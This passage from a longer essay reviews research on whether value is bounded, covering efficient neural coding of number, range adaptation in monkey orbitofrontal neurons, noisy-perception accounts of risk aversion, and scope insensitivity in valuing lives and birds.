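Whether an agent's decision utility is bounded depends on how the agent uses the signal. Suppose two agents whose neurons fire identically must choose between one unit for certain and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 units. The first agent averages the signals, so it values the sure unit at 0.5 and the gamble at about 0.01. Its decision utility is bounded, and no prize could raise the gamble's value above 0.01. The second agent recovers the amounts from the signals before averaging, so it values the sure unit at 1 and the gamble at 10, and its decision utility is not bounded.

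### How to spend a limited range

The formula x/(1 + x) was an arbitrary choice. Under the efficient coding hypothesis, the expected encoding function depends on three things: a limit on the signal, how often each input occurs, and an objective such as keeping errors small.

If a signal can range from 0 to 100 pulses, with noise that has a constant standard deviation of 2 pulses, it could represent the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in different ways. A linear code assigns about a tenth of a pulse to each unit, so the noise produces an error of about 20 units everywhere, which is tolerable at 900 but makes the code useless at 5. A logarithmic code with the same total range has an error of about 14 per cent of the number, or 1.4 at 10 and about 140 at 1,000. It is more precise than the linear code below about 145 and less precise above. If small numbers are much more common than large ones, the logarithmic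 code has smaller errors on average.

The best code can be found from the slope of the encoding function, μ′(x). With noise σ, the error at x is roughly σ/μ′(x), so a steeper slope means greater precision. The limited range fixes the total rise of the function, so making it steeper in one place means making it flatter elsewhere. If p(x) is the frequency of x, the average error is the sum, over all inputs, of

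p(x) σ / μ′(x).

A little extra slope at x reduces the total error at the rate p(x)σ/μ′(x)². In the best code this rate is the same at every x, because otherwise moving some slope from one input to another would reduce the error further. The slope must therefore be proportional to the square root of p(x). If frequencies fall as 1/x², the slope is proportional to 1/x, which makes μ(x) logarithmic. The derivation doesn't assume Weber's law or anything about how large numbers feel to people.

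It does depend on the objective. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026), in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, give a general solution that covers two other objectives, and a standard result from research on vision covers a fourth, in which the code conveys as much information as possible about the input. For frequencies that fall as 1/x², the results are:

| Objective | Slope proportional to | Encoding function, up to scale and starting point | Ceiling as x grows? |
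|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average error | p(x)^(1/2) | log x | No |
| Smallest average squared error | p(x)^(1/3) | x^(1/3) | No |
| Most reward from choosing the larger of two numbers | p(x)^(2/3) | 1 − x^(−1/3) | Yes |
| Most information about the input | p(x) | 1 − 1/x | Yes |

The logarithm and the cube root fit into a limited firing range only if there is a largest input. Anyone who combines logarithmic perception with a maximum firing rate therefore has to specify that input and explain what happens above it. The other two functions fit every number, however large, into a finite range. But they flatten out because large numbers are rare, not because they matter less. If errors about large numbers were especially serious, the objective would have to weight them more heavily, and the best code would be steeper there.

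The kind of limit also affects whether the signal has a ceiling. In *Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time*, Heng, Woodford and Polania (2025) limit the average squared strength of the signal instead of its maximum. They assume that the logarithms of the numbers follow a bell curve and that the observer wants to minimise squared error. The best average signal is then a linear function of the logarithm of the number shown. It has no ceiling, because rare strong signals hardly affect the average. Precision improves with viewing time, up to a limit. They found that this model fitted data from 400 people in four experiments better than a rival in which errors come from a penalty for adjusting a default response.

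### The same number in different ranges

If a nervous system spends its capacity efficiently, its precision about a number should depend on which other numbers it has to represent. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford tested this with 36 people, who saw clouds of dots for half a second and estimated how many there were. Participants knew the range in advance, and the range was always centred on 60. When the cloud contained exactly 60 dots, the spread of their estimates depended strongly on the range:

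| Range of possible numbers | Width | Standard deviation of estimates of 60 | Variance | Average error over all numbers, as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 20 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 19.7% |
| 40 to 80 | 40 | 6.8 | 46.2 | 14.5% |
| 30 to 90 | 60 | 8.4 | 70.6 | 11.6% |

The observed variance in the third row of the table, 70.6, is much closer to what we would expect if variance grew in proportion to the width of the range than if it grew with the square of the width. Based on the first two rows, proportional growth would give a variance of about 75, while growth with the square would give about 94, after allowing for some constant noise in the response. The simplest explanation would be that the brain stretches a fixed internal scale over whatever range it expects, but variance would then grow with the square of the width, because the standard deviation of the noise, measured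 in dots, would grow in proportion to the width.

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford explain this by supposing that the brain can make its estimates more precise by using more energy to collect more signals. Each signal has a limited range, as it would if it came from a neuron with a maximum firing rate. With n signals, the standard deviation of the error is proportional to w/√n, where w is the width of the range of possible values. If n were fixed, errors would grow in proportion to w. When the brain balances the energy it uses against the reward for accuracy, the best n in the estimation task is proportional to w, so the standard deviation grows as √w and the variance as w.

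When people choose the larger of two quantities, the best n is proportional to √w, and the standard deviation should grow as w^(3/4). In a second experiment, people saw five red and five blue numerals, drawn from either 35 to 65 or 10 to 90, and chose the colour with the higher average. An exponent of 3/4 fitted their choices better than 1/2 or 1. It also fitted another team's data on choices between lotteries and sure amounts of money. People chose correctly 80.2 per cent of the time in the wide range, compared with 77.4 per cent in the narrow range.

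The main result, that the imprecision of 60 depends on the range in which it appears, seems secure, but some details are in doubt. The study estimated an exponent from only three range widths in one task and two in the other, so other curves might also fit, and one task used dots while the other used numerals. It also found no scalar variability, which is often considered a hallmark of the number sense. In the estimation task, participants answered on a slider that ended at the limits of the range, which by itself reduces the spread of answers in a narrow range. But models with only this effect fitted worse, and a similar study with an unchanging slider also found that variance grew in proportion to the width.

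Adaptation to the range did not remove all compression. In the estimation task, a logarithmic encoding function fitted better than a straight line, and Prat-Carrabin and Woodford estimate that it describes about 88 per cent of people. In the discrimination task, neither function fitted clearly better, and the logarithm describes an estimated 46 per cent. They suggest that people keep a logarithmic code suited to a lifetime in which small numbers are more common, and adjust its precision to the task. The noise around a given number changes with the task, though the long-term code may be hard to change.

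### Neurons that rescale value

The best evidence about neurons that represent value, rather than numbers of dots, comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) recorded from this region while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons there, called offer value cells, fire according to how much a particular juice on offer is worth to the animal.

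These cells undergo range adaptation, meaning that their responses rescale to fit the span of values currently on offer. If a cell can add at most v pulses a second to its resting rate, and the largest amount on offer is Q, then under complete adaptation an amount q adds

v × q/Q.

If v, the range of a neuron's firing rate, is 50 pulses a second, each drop of juice adds 10 pulses a second when offers go up to five drops, and 5 when they go up to ten. The firing rate has a ceiling, but the amount of juice needed to reach it depends on the range of offers. This is strong evidence against the premise that an outcome always produces the same signal.

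The response within each range was also close to a straight line. Of 447 responses, some curved upwards and others downwards, and the average curvature was small. For most of the offers in the experiment, the monkeys would have earned more juice if the cells had followed a step function, staying silent below some amount and firing at full rate above it, than with a linear response. Earlier analyses had selected the cells by assuming linear responses, which could have biased the result. Rustichini and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with curved and stepped alternatives, and again found that nearly linear functions fitted best. Over these small amounts of juice, the neurons thought to provide the main input to the choice show little compression.

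Range adaptation creates a problem for the monkey. Suppose that offers of juice A go up to two drops and offers of juice B up to five. The cells that encode A then fire at half their maximum rate for one drop of A, and the cells that encode B do so for two and a half drops of B. If the monkey chose by comparing these firing rates, it would treat the two amounts as equally good. If offers of B then went up to ten drops, half the maximum rate would correspond to five drops of B, and the monkey would demand twice as much B for one drop of A.

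Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by doubling or halving the range of amounts offered for one juice partway through. If choices followed the raw firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices should have changed by a factor of two. The ratio of the exchange rates before and after the change averaged 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Some later stage must therefore correct for the rescaling, perhaps by changing the strength of connections from the offer value cells, though nobody had observed this directly. The monkeys evidently chose by the amount of juice that a firing rate stood for in its context, so the second premise of the firing-rate argument also fails in this experiment.

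The monkeys chose less consistently in sessions with wider ranges, more often taking the less valuable offer, as one would expect if the same firing range had to cover more juice. The width of the range and the consistency of choice correlated at −0.41 in one monkey and −0.26 in the other. Adaptation still seems to help. The monkeys lost only about 5 per cent of what they could have gained over random choice. When Rustichini and colleagues simulated choices a tenth as sensitive to value, as a rough stand-in for neurons without adaptation, the loss was 55 per cent.

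Complete adaptation is an idealisation. *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) reports recordings from two monkeys in which neurons adjusted to both the highest and the lowest value on offer, but only partially. As a result, the lowest offer produced more activity in some ranges than in others, and in a simulation this made choices less consistent. In a human brain imaging study, *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, people chose between a fixed immediate payment and various delayed ones, and activity that tracked value in several brain regions fitted the predictions of range adaptation.

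### Choices that move with the range

In other experiments, preferences did shift. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021), in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, gave three monkeys choices between a safe amount of blackcurrant juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. They kept the range of rewards constant for weeks before changing it. One monkey had 22 days with amounts up to 0.5 ml, 31 days with amounts up to 1 ml, and 17 days with amounts between 0.5 and 1 ml.

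Bujold and colleagues found the safe amount of juice that each monkey treated as equal to a gamble, and built a utility function from these amounts. The functions stretched and shifted when the range of rewards changed. If the utility of juice were fixed, the function for a narrow range would have been a section of the function for the wide range. The adjustment was usually incomplete even after months, so earlier rewards continued to influence the monkeys' choices. Bujold and colleagues assigned 0 to the smallest reward and 1 to the largest, so the evidence for adaptation is the shape of the function between those points, which reflects the risks that the monkeys accepted.

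In people, researchers have tried to determine which rule the rescaling follows. Under range normalisation, the brain codes a reward R by its position between the lowest and highest rewards in its context:

(R − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Divisive normalisation, which many researchers have borrowed from work on perception, divides the reward by the sum of all the rewards in the context. This rule and range normalisation both produce a number between 0 and 1 when rewards are positive, and in many experiments they predict nearly the same choices. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* distinguishes them by varying the number of options. Participants learned from experience the average reward for each symbol, in contexts with two or three symbols. Later they chose between pairs of symbols from all the contexts.

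| Average payoff of the symbol | Other payoffs in its context | Divisive rule | Range rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 14 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 86 | 50 and 14 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 50 | 14 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 50 | 32 and 14 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 50 | 86 and 14 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Under the divisive rule, a third symbol should make the best one in its context seem much worse, but it did not. If anything, people chose the best symbols from three-symbol contexts slightly more often. Across eight experiments with 500 participants, the results favoured range normalisation. People preferred a symbol worth 50 from a context where the maximum was 50 to one also worth 50 from a context where the maximum was 86.

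The range rule did not fit perfectly either. People still chose the symbols that paid 86 more often than the best symbols from the narrower contexts, which complete rescaling would not predict. They also treated middling symbols almost like the worst ones, so the rule needs an added curve between the worst and best values. Both rules have a ceiling set by the context. If the worst reward is 14, the range rule gives a reward of 86 the value 1 when it is the best available, but only about 0.09 when the best is 860.

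Brochard and colleagues found signs of a similar shift in loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In their model, neurons that combine gains and losses have a limited firing range, and their input connections adjust to keep them from reaching the limit. When possible gains cover a wider range, the neurons become less sensitive to each unit of gain, so losses weigh relatively more. They reanalysed two brain-imaging studies in which people accepted or rejected gambles, and found that loss aversion did adapt to the range of gains. The studies had different participants, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

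These results don't necessarily contradict the 220 sessions in which preferences stayed the same. Rustichini and colleagues measured how much of one juice a monkey would trade for another. Bujold and colleagues measured attitudes to risk, and the learning experiments measured values that people had learned in different contexts and had to recall. A brain might correct for rescaling when two familiar goods are side by side but not when it has to recall a value learned elsewhere. Nobody has tested all three in one experiment, so this explanation is a guess. Which result is typical makes little difference to the firing-rate argument, because choices either escape the signal's ceiling, if later stages correct the signal, or have a ceiling that moves with the range.

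### Why a moving scale could evolve

Two evolutionary models explain why a bounded signal of pleasure might have an adjustable scale. Both start from the question of what kind of feelings natural selection would favour in an animal that uses them to make choices.

According to Robson and Samuelson, bounds on utility by themselves "pose no obstacles". If z is an outcome's contribution to evolutionary fitness, selection could produce the utility A + Bz, with B small enough to keep every feasible outcome between 0 and 1. This changes only the zero and unit of the scale, so the agent's choices between gambles stay the same. It requires a largest feasible z. If z had no limit, the agent would need a curve such as z/(1 + z) to keep every outcome within the bounds, and that would change some of those choices.

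The difficulty comes from combining the bounds with imperfect discrimination. If B is tiny, good and bad options feel almost the same, and the agent confuses them. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) illustrates the problem with a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. The amount of fruit depends on the agent's action and on luck, and happiness always lies between 0 and 1. The agent picks the action with the highest expected happiness but can't rank two actions whose expected happiness differs by less than some threshold.

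Suppose that one route yields 10 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 9, and that luck makes each yield vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rises in a straight line from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 20 pieces, the routes differ by only 0.05 in expected happiness. An agent that can't detect differences below 0.1 can't choose between them. Now suppose that happiness is 0 below 9.5 pieces and 1 above. The better route reaches 9.5 pieces about 60 per cent of the time and the other about 40 per cent, so expected happiness differs by about 0.2, which the agent can detect.

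Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is the best happiness function in their model. As the detection threshold shrinks towards zero, the best position for the step approaches the average yield of the best available action. The step must therefore move when opportunities change. In their extended model, its best position depends on everything that helps predict what the agent could achieve, including its own past results and those of its peers. This would explain why people get used to success and compare themselves with their neighbours.

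Robson and Samuelson add a second choice later in life. The steep part of the utility function should then move according to how the first choice turned out. But foreseeing this adjustment would distort the agent's first choice, so selection favours agents who don't foresee it. They suggest this is why people expect to be much happier in California than elsewhere, although those who live there report being no happier than other people.

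Both models assume that feelings have a ceiling, so they aren't evidence that one exists, but they do show what purpose it could serve. In Rayo and Becker's model, selection favours agents that gather more fruit, with no limit on how much is worth having. The bounded happiness function helps agents gather more because their chance of passing the target rises with their average yield. Ten pieces of fruit bring full happiness when the target is 9.5 and none when it is 20, and no fixed amount guarantees full happiness.

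The model also gives the strongest support for the second premise of the firing-rate argument, because its agent chooses by averaging a signal that is bounded at any given moment. Offered a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million pieces of fruit, and nothing otherwise, the agent would value the gamble at no more than 0.001, although the average yield is 1,000 pieces. But the model contains no such gambles. Every action in it has the same random variation around its average, so an agent that maximises its chance of reaching the target also maximises its average yield. When one option is a tiny chance of an enormous haul, the action most likely to reach the target need not have the highest average yield, and the proof that the step function is best no longer applies.

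## Money and risk: curved values or noisy perception

Many people would rather have $45 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. They are risk averse, meaning they accept less than a gamble's average payoff to avoid the gamble. They may choose this way because they value money on a compressed scale, since an agent that averaged a compressed signal would make the same choices. But people who value every dollar equally could also make these choices if their sense of the amounts is noisy.

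### Two curves without a ceiling

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of a person's wealth is proportional to its logarithm. He was trying to solve a paradox about risk, now called the St Petersburg game (Grimalda, Ottoboni and colleagues, *Money counts*, 2025). Under this rule, doubling a fortune adds the same utility whatever its size. Someone who valued wealth this way and had an even chance of ending up with $10,000 or $1 million would accept $100,000 for certain instead, although the gamble's average is $505,000.

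Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose, not how they should. It assigns value to gains and losses instead of to total wealth. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a power function to people's answers about gambles. For a gain of x dollars, it was

v(x) = x^0.88,

where 0.88 is the median exponent among participants. Doubling a gain multiplies its value by 1.84. The theory also includes loss aversion and replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities.

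Neither curve has an upper limit. Raising a gain from a million dollars to a trillion multiplies its prospect-theory value by about 190,000. Tversky and Kahneman's gambles involved hundreds of dollars, so the results could not have shown a ceiling far above that range.

### Why small bets are a problem for curved utility

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over small amounts. Someone with logarithmic utility and $50,000 should accept a coin toss that risks $100 to win just over $100.20. If the possible win were $110, someone with the same utility function would refuse only if they had less than $1,100. Yet people often decline small bets with better terms than these.

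One could respond that the utility of wealth is more curved than a logarithm. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this leads to absurd results. The following argument is a simple version of his. Suppose that a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so at any level of wealth. The next $110 must then add no more utility than the last $100 did. On a concave curve, the last $100 added at most 10/11 as much as the last $110. So each $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $110 before it. If the next $110 is worth one unit, then all further wealth, however great, is worth at most

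1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

In the other direction, each $110 lost costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $110 above it. Losing $880, which is eight such steps, therefore costs at least

1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸ ≈ 12.6 units.

This person would refuse an even chance of losing $880 or gaining any sum whatever, including a trillion dollars.

The person in Rabin's example has a bounded utility function, because no fortune can add more than eleven times the utility of the next $110. If we explain caution about small bets by the curvature of utility over total wealth, and assume that the caution persists at every level of wealth, then utility has a ceiling, but one so low that hardly anyone could have it.

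Rabin relied on introspection to claim that people would accept the large bets. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, cite experiments by Cox and colleagues in which no concave utility function of wealth fitted people's choices about small and large bets. Rabin and Richard Thaler proposed that people evaluate gains and losses separately from their wealth, as in prospect theory. This fits the choices better but doesn't explain why people would care about changes in wealth when money is useful only for what it can buy.

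### A cautious chooser who values money linearly

Khaw, Li and Woodford suggest that people often misjudge which option would serve them best because they rely on a noisy sense of how large the payoffs are, even when the sums are written down and can be read exactly. They cite a study of price estimates in which the spread of people's answers grew in proportion to the price, as it does when people estimate numbers of dots. This noisy sense matters when a problem is hard enough that people judge it by feel instead of calculating. Khaw, Li and Woodford don't claim that anyone would confuse $20 with $22 when offered one or the other.

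Consider a choice between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and nothing otherwise. The amounts produce two internal signals:

r = log X + noise, and s = log C + noise.

The noise in each signal is independent and follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, ν, for every amount. Many psychologists use this logarithmic code with constant noise to explain judgements of number.

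The chooser then has to decode the signals. A signal that suggests an unusually large amount is more likely to contain upward noise, so the best estimate is closer to the amounts the chooser expects. If the logarithms of the amounts on offer follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best estimate of log X is

βr + (1 − β)μ, where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

The weight β is 1 when there is no noise and falls towards 0 as noise increases. The best estimate of X in dollars is e^(α + βr), and the best estimate of C is e^(α + βs), with the same constant α.

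Finally, the chooser compares average payoffs. It takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X is greater than the estimate of C. After taking logarithms, α cancels, leaving

r − s > (1/β) log(1/p).

Across repeated trials, r − s has an average of log(X/C) and a standard deviation of √2 ν. The probability of taking the gamble is therefore

Φ{[log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/p)] / (√2 ν)},

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The chooser takes the gamble half the time when X/C = (1/p)^(1/β). Since β is less than 1, this ratio is greater than 1/p, the ratio for a fair bet.

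For example, in a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, people could pay five cents for an even chance of winning some larger amount. Khaw and colleagues fitted one participant's choices with σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07. These values give β = 0.93 and the following probabilities:

| Prize | Average payoff of the gamble | Probability of paying 5 cents for it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cents | 4.5 cents | 6% |
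| 10 cents | 5 cents | 31% |
| 11 cents | 5.5 cents | 68% |
| 12 cents | 6 cents | 91% |

The chooser accepts a fair bet less than a third of the time and is indifferent when the prize is about 10.5 cents. (Khaw and colleagues give 10.7, perhaps because they rounded the parameters.) The chooser turns down most fair bets because decoding pulls the estimates of the prize and the price closer together. When the prize is twice the price, the chooser typically treats it as only 1.91 times the price, so an even chance of winning it seems worth less than the price.

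This chooser wants the eleventh cent exactly as much as the first, and its rule earns the most money on average that anyone could earn from such noisy signals. An economist who saw only its typical choices could describe them with the utility function x^0.93. The exponent would describe the noise and the chooser's expectations, though, not how much it wants money. To produce prospect theory's exponent of 0.88, ν would have to be about 37 per cent of σ. (This comparison is rough, because prospect theory also changes the probabilities.)

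The chooser can't undo the compression because random noise leaves the chooser unsure of the amount, which makes some shrinkage the best response. If every amount X reliably felt like X^0.93, the chooser could undo it.

The model avoids Rabin's problem because the choice depends only on the ratio of the amounts. The chooser demands the same percentage above fair odds for five cents as for fifty dollars, so caution about small bets doesn't imply extreme caution about large ones.

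It also explains why people often seek risk when they face losses. If losing $10 seems less than twice as bad as losing $5, an even chance of losing $10 looks better than a sure loss of $5. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining another 1,000. In another, they imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer the same choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure option in the first problem and the gamble in the second, which no utility function of final wealth can explain.

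### Evidence from choices and brain imaging

Khaw and colleagues tested the model with 20 students at Columbia University. Each student made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of a prize worth between one and four times as much. The researchers used awkward numbers to discourage arithmetic. They repeated each choice, in random order, to measure how inconsistent the students were as well as how cautious.

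How often students took the gamble depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. For 19 of the 20 students, the evidence favoured a single curve relating choices to this ratio over a separate curve for each sure amount. The noisy-perception model also fitted better than rivals with the same number of parameters, in which people have a curved utility function and add random error to each option's value. Students who chose less consistently also tended to be more risk averse. The noisy-perception model predicts this because the same noise causes both. The rival models have separate parameters for randomness and risk aversion, so they don't predict this link.

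The model fit less well at the highest sure amount, $31.40, where choices were less sensitive to the prize. Khaw and colleagues suggest that students may have considered payments above $50 unlikely, so their estimates of large prizes rose too slowly. In the model, someone certain that no experimenter would offer more than $100 would never estimate a prize at more than $100, however large it was. The value they place on money would therefore appear bounded, but the bound would come from their beliefs about what is on offer.

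Because the chance of winning was always 58 per cent, the experiment can't show where the noise arises. Students might have had a noisy sense of the prize, or worked out the average payoff exactly and then remembered it imprecisely. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, acknowledge this and report a second experiment, in which 28 people said what they would pay for gambles whose prizes and probabilities varied independently. The best model had noise in the prize, in the probability and in the sums people considered as answers. For a given probability, the amount people would pay rose approximately as a power of the prize, with an exponent between 0 and 1. Valuations were therefore compressed, but the curve again had no upper limit.

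The most direct test is whether people with a less precise sense of number are more cautious with money. *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations* (Barretto-García, de Hollander and colleagues, 2023) measured both. In a brain scanner, participants judged which of two clouds of coins contained more. Outside it, they chose between a sure payoff and a 55 per cent chance of a larger one, with the payoffs shown as clouds of coins or as written numbers. Participants with a more precise representation of number in the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, chose more consistently and were less risk averse.

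In the preprint of the study, 64 participants chose as though the 55 per cent chance were about 45 per cent when payoffs were written numbers and 41 per cent when they were coins, which are harder to judge precisely. Precision in the coin-counting task correlated with risk attitudes at 0.35 for coin payoffs and 0.28 for written numbers, so it accounted for roughly a tenth of the differences in risk attitudes between people. The precision of the brain signals correlated with risk attitudes at 0.26 for coins but only 0.09 for written numbers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The behavioural link seems to extend to written sums, but the brain-imaging evidence is mostly about coins.

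Correlations between people could have other causes, such as differences in attention or education. De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, avoided this problem by varying the noise within each person. Thirty participants saw a safe and a risky payoff one after the other, so they had to remember whichever came first. Memory adds noise, which should pull the remembered payoff closer to what the person expects. A small risky payoff should then seem larger when it comes first, and a large one should seem smaller.

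Both effects appeared. When the risky option came first, participants chose as though the 55 per cent chance were 58 per cent at the lowest stakes and 37 per cent at the highest. The 58 per cent figure is weak evidence that people sought risk, because its 95 per cent interval, 48 to 67, includes the risk-neutral value of 55. The evidence for a difference between the two orders is stronger, because the difference appeared at every stake size. A standard expected-utility model, which gives an option the same value whether it comes first or second, could not reproduce the pattern. A similar experiment with 58 people and written numbers also showed the main effects of order and stakes.

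De Hollander and colleagues also compared trials on which the same person's brain signals were more or less precise. On the noisier trials, choices were less consistent and departed slightly further from risk neutrality, by 18.5 percentage points compared with 16.7 on the more precise trials. Stronger evidence of causation requires interfering with the representation itself. *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations*, a preprint, reports from magnetic stimulation of number-sensitive parts of the parietal cortex in 35 people that these representations have a causal role in economic choice.

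### Other explanations for caution

Noisy perception may not be the only cause of caution. Over large sums, each extra dollar almost certainly adds less value, because people buy what they need most first. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more risk averse as real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars, but multiplying hypothetical stakes by as much as 90 made little difference. Khaw and colleagues accept that diminishing value may add to caution about large gambles. But diminishing value would not show that people put a limit on the value of what money buys. A second million may add less than the first because the best uses for it have run out.

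Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a different explanation in 2006, which they called decision by sampling. In their theory, people have no stable scale of value for money. They judge a sum by comparing it with other sums that they remember or can see, and its value is the proportion of those sums that it exceeds. Small sums are more common than large ones, so value rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the sum grows.

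Suppose that someone remembers payments of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20, $50, $100 and $500. A payment of $15 is larger than four of the eight, so its value is 0.5. A payment of $200 is larger than seven, so its value is 0.875. Payments of $1,000 and $1 million are both larger than all eight, so both have a value of 1. This function is bounded at 1, but the amount at which it reaches that limit depends on which amounts the person remembers. If they also remember a $50,000 inheritance, $1 million again has a higher value than $1,000. The limit similarly depends on context when the brain adapts to a range of rewards.

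People may also undervalue gambles because gambles are hard to evaluate. Ryan Oprea (2024) tested this by removing the risk. Instead of a chance p of winning a prize X, he offered people the fraction p of X for certain. Half of $20 is $10, so risk aversion gives no reason to value it at less. According to Khaw and colleagues' 2022 paper, people's valuations still showed biases similar to those for gambles, even in size. An abstract in the Society for NeuroEconomics' *SNE Conference 2023 Abstract Book V2* (2023) reports that a person's biases in valuing riskless payments of this kind strongly predicted the same person's biases in valuing gambles.

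If participants understood that the payment was certain, these results are evidence against the idea that attitudes to risk cause all of the biases. Participants who mistook the payment for a gamble would produce the same pattern. The results also don't distinguish noisy perception from other difficulties in combining a fraction with an amount, and the two explanations may be much the same.

### Separating values from noise

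Researchers could test these explanations by distracting people or making the amounts harder to perceive. The noisy-perception model predicts that people would become more cautious, while a fixed utility function predicts only more errors. The evidence on distraction is mixed. Khaw and colleagues cite several studies in which people became more risk averse while holding letters or numbers in memory. A 2018 study by Olschewski and colleagues found mainly that choices became more random, with a small and statistically insignificant increase in risk aversion, but Khaw and colleagues question how that study measured risk aversion.

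Researchers could also print the average payoff beside each option. People who are cautious because they misjudge the amounts should then become less cautious, whereas people who really want the second $50 less than the first should make the same choices as before. To test decision by sampling, researchers could vary the amounts people have recently seen while keeping the average and spread the same. If value depends on rank, adding several amounts between $20 and $30 should widen the difference in value between those two sums. In Khaw and colleagues' model, which describes expectations by their average and spread alone, the added amounts should make little difference.

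*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar account of encoding and decoding to people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The paper finds that people encode probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1. An experimenter who ignores errors in how people judge the chance of winning could mistake them for a curve in how people value the prize.

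The predicted link between noise and caution also has limits. Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves that noisier signals pull estimates closer to prior expectations when the noise is symmetric and the expectations follow a symmetric distribution whose logarithm is concave. The bell curve that Khaw and colleagues use for expectations meets these conditions on a logarithmic scale. The result doesn't hold in general without them, so a person with lopsided expectations might not become more cautious as noise increases.

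Preferences can look unstable even after allowing for noise. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) examined the common finding that people seem more risk averse when they choose between options than when they put a price on them. They showed that random error can produce such differences even when preferences are stable. Under tests that allow for this, between 80 and 90 per cent of the experiments in two collections, of 323 and 424, were consistent with stable preferences. But when they linked each person's choices to their valuations and made stronger assumptions about the noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. Choices showed more risk aversion in roughly half the groups, and valuations did in the other half.

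O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that noise doesn't bias answers in either direction. In Khaw and colleagues' model, noise does bias answers, by an amount that can depend on how the experimenter asks the question. The rejections could therefore mean that preferences change with the method, or that the assumption about noise is wrong.

There is good evidence, especially from the effects of presentation order, that noisy perception contributes to people's caution about small stakes, but researchers can't yet say how much of the caution it explains. This uncertainty weakens any inference from choices about money to a limit on value, because someone who cares equally about every dollar may still choose as though later dollars mattered less. The noisy-perception model doesn't show that people value money linearly, either. Khaw and colleagues assume linear value over small stakes, and the choices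 they observed would also fit a combination of noise and some real curvature in value.

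## Lives and other moral goods: how judgements respond to number

Extra money may add less value once people have met their most urgent needs, but the thousandth person rescued from a flood gains as much as the first. Yet the value people place on protecting lives, animals and wild places often rises far more slowly than the number at stake, and sometimes doesn't rise at all. People may care less about each additional life, or the pattern may come from how they arrive at an answer.

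### The survey about birds in oil ponds

Economists use contingent valuation to put a price on things that nobody sells, such as clean lakes. They describe a programme that would protect the good and ask people what they would pay for it. If the answers measure value, people should offer more when the programme protects more. The best-known test of this is in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), a monograph first published in 1992. The test concerned putting nets over uncovered oil ponds to save migrating birds, which mistake the ponds for water and die in them.

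Richard Carson, an economist who defends contingent valuation against its critics, describes the design of the bird-net study in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). Shoppers in Atlanta malls, many of them young, filled in the questionnaire themselves. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The questionnaire also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in each.

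If offers had risen in proportion to the birds, the last group would have offered $8,000. Few households could pay that, so limited budgets would hold offers down somewhat, but they don't explain why people who could afford $80 offered hardly any more for a hundred times as many birds.

Psychologists have proposed several shapes for the curve that relates value to number. With n for the number saved, they make these predictions about the survey:

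| Shape | Example | Value of 200,000 birds compared with 2,000 | Upper limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 100 times | No |
| Power | n^0.32 | 4.4 times | No |
| Logarithmic | log n | 1.6 times | No |
| Saturating | n/(n + 200) | 1.1 times | Yes |
| Falling | Rises to a peak, then declines | Less, if the peak is below 2,000 | Yes |

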